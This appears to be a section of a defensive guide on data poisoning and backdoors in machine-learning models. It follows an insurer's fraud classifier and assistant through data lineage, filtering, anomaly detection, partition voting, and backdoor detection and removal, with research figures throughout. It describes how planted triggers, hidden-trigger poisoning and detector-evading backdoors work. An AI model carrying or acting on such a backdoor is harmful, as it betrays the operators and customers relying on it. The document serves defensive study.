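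The AI Data Security sheet recommends that suppliers certify their data, but it also describes filtering at web scale as a "best-effort endeavor". At that scale, spot checks can easily miss poisoned pages. Suppose a collection has one billion pages, of which 250 are poisoned. If the curator reads 10,000 pages chosen at random, the chance of seeing at least one poisoned page is about 0.25%. For a 95% chance, the curator would have to read about 12 million pages. At a minute each, that is 200,000 hours, or a year's work for about 100 people, and they would still have to recognise a poisoned page when they saw it. Automated filters can read every page, but they may also fail to recognise the poisoned ones.

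The table shows which statements a supplier of web-scale data could reasonably sign.

| Statement | Could the supplier honestly sign it? |
|---|---|
| The dataset contains no malicious material | No |
| The dataset contains nothing we know to be compromised | Yes, even without looking |
| This is the file we released on 1 March | Yes, and the buyer can check the hash |
| Our filter caught 180 of 200 poisoned pages that an outside tester planted | Yes, if the test took place |
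| We did not use a particular named dataset | Yes, if the supplier keeps good records |
| We will notify customers within three days of finding bad data | Yes, as a promise in a contract |

Narrow questions are easier to answer truthfully. Friedman and Leiserson cite a precedent from US hardware procurement, where government contractors must certify that they don't use components from three named Chinese companies. A supplier could answer a similar question about one dataset without revealing its whole list of datasets. The buyer would still have to trust the supplier, but according to the memo, contract law and laws against false claims offer some protection if the requirement is clear enough. An outside assessor could also inspect the records without publishing them.

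### Using lineage after an incident

Suppose the insurer discovers in mid-June that a contractor deliberately mislabelled a batch of 2,000 claims in March. The insurer retrains its classifier each month on the previous three months' claims, about 60,000 in total. Its lineage records show which versions were trained on the bad batch.

| Version | Trained on claims from | Used the bad batch? |
|---|---|---|
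| March | December to February | No |
| April | January to March | Yes |
| May | February to April | Yes |
| June | March to May | Yes |

The insurer can return to the March version while it trains a replacement on the other 58,000 claims from March to May. It needs the replacement because the March version's training data doesn't reflect changes in fraud since February. Without the records, the insurer would know only that some labels were wrong, and might have to throw away all 60,000 claims or check every one.

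The records also need to show how the insurer trained each version. If it started each month from the previous version's parameters instead of from scratch, the bad batch could still influence the July version, even though July's training data would begin in April. The replacement should therefore start from scratch or from the March version.

Labels can also carry the damage forward if the insurer recorded some claims as honest in April and May only because the classifier had passed them. The insurer can find these labels if it logged where each one came from. It also needs to know which version scored each claim to review the payments that the three affected versions let through.

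The language model is a harder case. If a public dataset turns out to be poisoned, the insurer could check an AIBOM within minutes to see whether its assistant's model used that dataset, provided the developer listed it. *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026), from the French cyber agency ANSSI, says such lists shorten the response to vulnerabilities and breaches, although it gives no figures. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group adds that a list isn't enough unless it is connected to security advisories and scanning tools. The advisory and the AIBOM must then use the same identifier or hash for the dataset, since one dataset can have several names.

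The insurer can't remove the bad data from a model that somebody else pretrained. It could switch to a model without that dataset in its lineage, or restrict the assistant's tasks until the developer releases a retrained version. If the developer never published a list of datasets, the insurer would have to ask the stranger who uploaded the model, who may not know.

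## How well do quarantine, preprocessing and testing work?

Lineage records can show the insurer where a dataset came from, but someone still has to examine its contents. Suppose the insurer buys 50,000 labelled claims from a data broker to improve its fraud classifier. The broker's signature is valid, but the data has five faults, some accidental and some planted. The table shows which step of the recommended process is most likely to catch each one.

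| Fault in the purchased data | Most likely to catch it | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Malware in one invoice file | Malware scan | Anything the scanner doesn't recognise |
| 2,000 mileages recorded in kilometres | Review | Values that are plausible in either unit |
| One fraudulent claim copied 400 times and labelled honest | Deduplication | One copy, still mislabelled |
| 50 fraudulent claims with absurd costs, labelled honest | Anomaly detection | Very little |
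| 300 fraudulent claims with ordinary costs and an odd product code, labelled honest | Possibly a comparison of labels by product code | Perhaps all 300, enough for a backdoor |

### Isolation, scanning and review

The insurer first quarantines the files on an isolated machine. The machine must have its own accounts and no shared drives, or an infected file could still spread.

The next step is a malware scan. Like the scanners for model files, it misses new methods of hiding malicious code. It also will not catch any poisoned claims, because a false label contains no code.

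The Australian Cyber Security Centre's supply-chain guidance describes data review as a check that the data is as expected and free of obvious errors. Checking each mileage on its own would miss many of the values in kilometres, because 48,000 is plausible for a three-year-old car in either unit. Comparing garages would work better. If one group's mileages are about 60% higher than everyone else's for cars of the same age, the insurer should ask the broker about units.

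People can also read a sample of the claims. If an investigator checks 500 chosen at random, there is a 95% chance that the sample includes at least one of the 300 backdoor claims, and on average it would include three. But each looks like an ordinary honest claim, so the investigator would have to look into the repair itself to discover the fraud. Even then, three wrong labels in 500 is an error rate of 0.6%, which the insurer might well attribute to careless labelling.

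### Deduplication

The agencies recommend deduplication mainly because repeated records can make a model fit its training data too closely and do worse on new cases. In the AI Data Security sheet, the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners suggest hashing, fuzzy matching and clustering. Hashing finds exact copies. Fuzzy matching also finds records that differ only in details such as spelling or formatting, and clustering groups similar records for comparison.

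Deduplication would cut the 400 copies of the fraudulent claim to one, greatly reducing the claim's influence. It would not remove the 300 backdoor claims, because they come from different garages and describe different repairs. It would probably also miss the documents that Souly and colleagues used to plant backdoors, because each began with a different text and ended with different random tokens.

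A loose matching rule also deletes genuine records. Many honest windscreen claims involve the same car model, the same glass and the same fixed price, so they look nearly identical. If the insurer removed them as duplicates, the classifier would be trained on too few honest windscreen claims and might treat ordinary ones as suspicious.

### Anomaly detection and sanitisation

An anomaly detector looks for records that are far from the rest. Suppose bumper repairs cost £600 on average with a standard deviation, a measure of typical spread, of £150. A claim for £9,000 is 56 standard deviations above the average:

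(9,000 − 600) ÷ 150 = 56

Any detector would flag it, but one of the backdoor claims, for a £640 repair, is only 0.27 standard deviations above the average. If the insurer removed the 1% of claims with the most unusual costs, it would discard 500 records and catch about three of the 300 backdoor claims, about as many as it would catch by removing 500 records at random.

The poison in this case is unusual only in how the product code relates to the label. If 5% of all claims are fraudulent, the chance that 300 ordinary claims with the same product code would all be honest is 0.95^300, or about one in five million. Listing the codes that never appear with fraud would therefore put this code near the top. Someone would still need to investigate the result, because some repairs really do involve very little fraud. The method also becomes much harder to use if the trigger is a combination of ordinary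 features, since 5,000 product codes form about 12.5 million pairs.

An automatic filter would also delete honest claims of a new kind, such as the first for electric-car batteries, so the insurer would do better to send unusual claims to an investigator.

Of the other sanitisation techniques, sampling helps little here. If the insurer kept a random half of the data, about 150 of the backdoor claims would remain. Normalisation, which puts values into a standard form, could help more. If the insurer deleted every product code that wasn't on an official parts list, the trigger would never reach the classifier, provided the insurer cleaned incoming claims in the same way. The 300 wrong labels would still be there, though, and might make the classifier slightly more lenient.

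### Filters that use the model's own representations

Poisoned records that look ordinary in the raw data may stand out inside a trained model. A neural network turns each input into a list of numbers, called a representation, before it gives an answer. If a trigger reliably predicts a label, training tends to make the network respond strongly to it, so the poisoned records have similar representations.

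Tran, Li and Mądry used this effect to build a filter in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (2018). They trained a network on the suspect data, then took all the records with one label and found the direction in which the network's representations of them varied most. They scored each record by its squared distance from the average along that direction and removed the records with the highest scores. After repeating this for every label, they trained a network from scratch on the remaining records.

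Tran and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images with 5,000 training images for each of ten labels. As few as 250 poisoned images made a network misclassify more than 90% of test images that contained the trigger. The filter often removed all the poisoned images, and the retrained network's error rate on images with the trigger was then within one percentage point of a clean network's. When they ran the same calculation on the raw images, the signal was too weak to detect.

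The filter needs an estimate of how many records could be poisoned, and it removes 1.5 times that number from every label. With an estimate of 250, it would discard 375 images from each of ten labels, or 3,750 in total, of which at most 250 are poisoned. It also requires training the model twice, which is practical for the insurer's classifier but not for a large language model.

Tran and colleagues proved that the method works when the average representations of the clean and poisoned records are far enough apart. If σ is the spread of the representations and ε is the poisoned share of the records with that label, the proof requires:

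(distance between the averages)² ≥ 6σ² ÷ ε

At a poisoned share of 5%, as in the CIFAR-10 test, the guarantee requires the averages to be about 11 times the spread apart. The insurer's 300 backdoor claims would be about 0.6% of those labelled honest, which raises the requirement to about 31 times. The filter may work with less separation, but the requirement gets harder to meet as clean data is added, even though a backdoor may need hardly any more poisoned records.

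*Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) describes poisoned images that were not outliers even in the model's representations. In its test, 100 of 800 images were poisoned and the filter flagged 135. The filter found none of the poisoned images in most of the experiments and almost half of them in the best one, even though the researchers had specified which category to search. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) adapts the filtering method to models that process program code.

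Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) report in *Phantom Transfer* that none of the eleven data-level defences they tested reliably stopped their poisoned data, although audits of the trained models sometimes detected the poisoning.

### Does more clean data help?

In the sheet, the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners advise outnumbering poisoned data with clean data if the poisoned examples are "small in number". They don't define a small number, and the advice fails against backdoors even when the condition is met, since Souly and colleagues' experiments used only 250 poisoned documents.

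For example, if the insurer adds another 50,000 correctly labelled claims without the odd product code, the classifier learns more about ordinary claims. But its only examples with the code are still the 300 false ones, so nothing corrects what it learned from them. Correctly labelled fraudulent claims that contain the code would help a great deal, but to look for them the insurer would have to know that the code was the trigger.

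The agencies say that one way to get more clean data is augmentation, which means creating slightly altered copies of existing records. This could make the poisoning worse if the insurer hasn't found the poisoned claims first. Adding four altered copies of every claim would turn 50,000 claims into 250,000 and 300 poisoned claims into 1,500. The poisoned share would stay at 0.6%, but the number of poisoned claims matters more for a simple backdoor.

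The percentage of poisoned data does matter for some kinds of poisoning. Draganov and colleagues found that 2,000 poisoned examples among 5,000 had about as much effect as 4,000 among 10,000. Both are 40% of the data, a far larger share than an outsider could normally plant. In the simple detector that Kloft and Laskov analysed, the attacker's share of new data also limited how far the attack could move the average.

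The agencies' advice makes the most sense for false claims, because true statements in the training data may counteract them. Adding a licensed repair guide could correct a false claim about bumpers, but it wouldn't help with products the guide doesn't cover. The agencies note that the measure applies only during training, so it can't correct a model that has already been trained.

### Splitting the data between models

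Filters and extra data can reduce the risk, but neither gives the insurer a guarantee about a particular decision. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) provides one by dividing the training records into separate parts, training a model on each part, and letting the models vote. A fixed calculation on each record alone decides which part it goes into, so adding one record can't move any of the others. One poisoned record therefore reaches only one model and can change at most one vote.

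Suppose the insurer trains 50 models this way, and 37 classify a claim as fraudulent while 13 classify it as honest. In the worst case, each poisoned record an attacker adds lands in a different part and changes one vote from fraudulent to honest.

| Poisoned records added | Votes for fraudulent | Votes for honest | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37 | 13 | Fraudulent |
| 11 | 26 | 24 | Fraudulent |
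| 12 | 25 | 25 | Tie, so the tie-break rule decides |

The decision is certain to stay the same if up to 11 records are added, whatever they contain. This is a lower limit, since one bad record would rarely change a model's vote in practice. Altering an existing record counts as two changes, one removal and one addition, so the decision is guaranteed to stay the same only if no more than five records are altered.

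The guarantee lowers accuracy because each model learns from so little data. Levine and Feizi split CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images into 50 parts. The individual models were right 56% of the time and their vote 70% of the time, compared with 92% to 93% for the ordinary networks in Tran and colleagues' experiments. For at least half the test images, the vote was correct and guaranteed to stay correct if up to nine training images were added or removed. With 250 parts, the vote's accuracy fell to 56% and the guarantee covered only five changes, because the weaker models disagreed more often.

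A vote of this kind can be guaranteed against at most half as many poisoned records as there are models. To cover the 300 backdoor claims, the insurer would need at least 600 models. Each would be trained on about 83 claims, only about four of them fraudulent, which is too little data to train a useful fraud classifier.

Levine and Feizi got much better results when they assumed that an attacker could change only the labels. All the models could then use the same features learned from the unlabelled images, and each used the labels from its own part. With 1,000 parts, the vote was right 89% of the time and withstood 392 changed labels for at least half the test images. This version suits an insurer that trusts its claims but not its labelling contractor. It would offer no guarantee against a garage that writes misleading claims, because the attack would then include the claims as well as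 the labels.

### When the models fail together

An ensemble protects a system only if poisoned records reach a minority of its models. In many common ensembles, each model trains on its own random sample of the same data, and the samples overlap. If each of 50 models trained on a random half of the records, one poisoned record would reach about 25 of them.

Splitting the training data between models doesn't help if a bad source supplied many of the records. If a contractor deliberately mislabelled 2,000 claims and the insurer divided them evenly among 50 models, each would get 40, and all 50 might learn the same mistake. The insurer could instead put all the claims a contractor labelled into one part, so that a dishonest contractor could affect only one model. The parts would then differ in size and in the kinds of claims they contained, which would probably make the individual models less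 accurate.

If three models each have an independent 10% chance of being compromised, at least two of them will be compromised 2.8% of the time. If all three were built on the same downloaded model, one backdoor in it could compromise all of them, and the risk would be back at 10%. Buying the models from different vendors wouldn't help if the vendors had all started from the same public model.

Training models with and without a suspect source can still help to trace bad data. But this would work for the insurer only if its test claims included the unusual product code and one of the models was trained without the broker's data.

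### Testing the trained model

After the insurer releases the data for training, it can test the classifier for backdoors as well as accuracy. *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) tested several ways to detect backdoors in language models. Its benchmark has about 800 backdoored models, with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. It assumed that the tester had the model's weights and knew what kind of bad behaviour to look for, but had no training data or clean copy of the model to compare it with.

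The simplest method worked best. The researchers added each of about 24,000 words or word fragments to about 150 prompts, then ranked the words and fragments by how often they produced the bad behaviour. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 tests and in the top three in 17. Three methods that used optimisation to search for harmful inputs were more sophisticated but never found the trigger.

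These results overstate how well the method would work on an unknown model, because Hughes and colleagues had put the trigger among the candidates. The test shows whether a tester would recognise a trigger after trying it, which is easier than finding one. Checking 24,000 candidates on 150 prompts requires 3.6 million answers, and testing all two-word combinations would mean checking 576 million candidates.

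The paper doesn't give a single false-alarm rate, but false leads were a serious problem. In one safety classifier, 97% of random candidates changed the answer from unsafe to safe, so the real trigger's top ranking was uninformative. In another model, the trigger ranked 345th. Measuring how candidates affected the model's internal workings removed most of the false leads. A model that so many random words can manipulate probably isn't fit for release, even if it has no trigger.

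The insurer has an advantage over these testers because it holds the training data. It could take every product code in the broker's claims, add each one to 150 known fraudulent claims, and see which codes make the classifier pass them. The trigger would be among those codes, so nobody would have to guess it, and running a small classifier millions of times takes little computing power. This would probably be the insurer's best test for the backdoor in the table, though it would miss a trigger made of several features.

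### Poisoning that has no trigger

Some poisoned models need no trigger and insert an attacker's chosen words whenever they perform a particular task, such as writing verse. *Localize-and-Detect* (Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea, 2026) describes a way to look for them by comparing a fine-tuned model with the model it was built from. The method first finds the three tasks, from a list of 141, on which the two models' next-token predictions differ most. It then samples answers on those tasks and looks for words that keep appearing in the fine-tuned model's answers but never in the original's.

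In the main test, the method identified the correct task in 56 of 108 poisoned models (52%), but many of the attacks had barely worked. Among the 53 models that inserted the planted words in at least 60% of their answers on the task, it identified the correct task in 45 (85%). It wrongly flagged one of 30 clean models, because the phrase "make sure" kept appearing in that model's summaries. With so few clean models, the true false-alarm rate could be anywhere from well under 1% to about 17%.

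The shortlist of three tasks helps keep false alarms low. When Sun and colleagues checked all 141 tasks, they flagged 21 of the 30 clean models. But if the poisoned task wasn't on the list at all, the method cleared 100 of the 108 poisoned models. It also worked less well when the clean training data covered more tasks. In a smaller test with 12 poisoned models, it identified eight when the clean data covered 20 tasks and no more than two when it covered 40 or 100. Checking the top ten tasks brought the number back to eight, but generating the answers took more than three times as much computation.

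The insurer could use this method if it hired a contractor to fine-tune the assistant, since it would have both versions of the model. It would first need to write prompts for its own tasks, such as recommending a repair product. The method can't find poison in the original model, because both versions would contain it.

### Other tests and how attackers respond

Asking a model direct questions takes fewer resources, but it can produce many false alarms. When Draganov and colleagues did this, a judging model flagged every evaluation of the simpler attack, but also 30% of evaluations of a clean model. The questions worked much less well on models with a backdoor.

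*An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) tests a method that also needs no access to the weights. The method repeatedly gives a model its own answer as the next prompt, in the hope that the model will output its backdoor trigger. The best result was 10 triggers in 142 rounds, on a Qwen-3 model, so a tester may have to run many rounds before concluding anything from the absence of a trigger. Clean models produced 2 false triggers in 1,185 rounds, one of them an innocent mention of surveillance cameras.

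Microsoft's scanner for backdoored language models exploits their tendency to memorise poisoned examples. Besides the test on fixed outputs described earlier, *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports a test on six models that wrote insecure code. The scanner recovered a working trigger for most of them. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tests the underlying idea on a different backdoor, triggered by an obsession with Harry Potter. Of 512 texts that the model wrote without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor.

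A tester may also be able to detect a backdoor without running the model. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) examined only the weights of two small language models and found part of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors. In eight models trained to defeat the test, the trigger no longer ranked at the top overall, although traces of it remained in the weights. Attackers can practise against a published detector, so its success on older backdoors probably overstates its success on new ones.

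Operators can also watch for bad behaviour as it begins. The same threat analysis cites experiments in which a simple detector used a model's internal activity to identify when a backdoor was about to take effect, with an AUROC above 99% and without knowing the trigger. However, the models were built for the experiments, and the operator needs access to a model's internal activity while it runs.

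### Pruning and further training

If a test finds a backdoor in the fraud classifier, the insurer can drop the broker's data and retrain from scratch. It can't do that with the assistant's language model, so it would have to replace the model or try to remove the backdoor.

Pruning deletes parts of a model in the hope that the backdoor depends on fewer of them than the model's general abilities do. Hughes and colleagues tested this on the *ToxScreen* models. They measured general ability with MMLU, a multiple-choice test. Guessing scores 25% on it, and the unpruned models scored about 58%. The table gives approximate averages.

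| Backdoor | What they removed | Attack success rate | MMLU score afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers harmful requests | Nothing | 21% | 58% |
| Answers harmful requests | Half of the larger components | 7% to 10% | 43% to 45% |
| Answers harmful requests | Half of all individual weights | 2% | 30% |
| Writes in a negative tone | Nothing | 46% | 58% |
| Writes in a negative tone | Half of the larger components | 26% | 44% |
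| Writes in a negative tone | 90% | 61% to 81% | 24% |

Removing half of the larger components cut the first attack's success by more than half, but the models lost about a quarter of their MMLU score. Deleting individual weights almost eliminated the attack but left the models performing little better than guessing.

The second backdoor was even harder to remove. After pruning removed 90% of the model, the negative tone became more common, even though the model had lost its general knowledge. Some of that increase may be due to errors by the automatic judge, which was assessing text from a badly damaged model. Either way, the results don't support pruning as a general way to remove backdoors.

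Further training on clean data does not work reliably. It weakened Souly and colleagues' backdoors but hardly affected the poisoning in *Thought-Transfer*. It can also reduce accuracy, as in one of Souly and colleagues' experiments, so the insurer would have to repeat its ordinary accuracy tests after any attempt to remove a backdoor.

A more targeted approach disturbs the model's internal activity during training and teaches it to behave properly anyway. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites experiments in which this improved backdoor removal without knowledge of the trigger. Success is hard to confirm, though, because a tester who doesn't know the trigger can't check whether it still works. Researchers can measure removal in their own models only because they planted the backdoors themselves.
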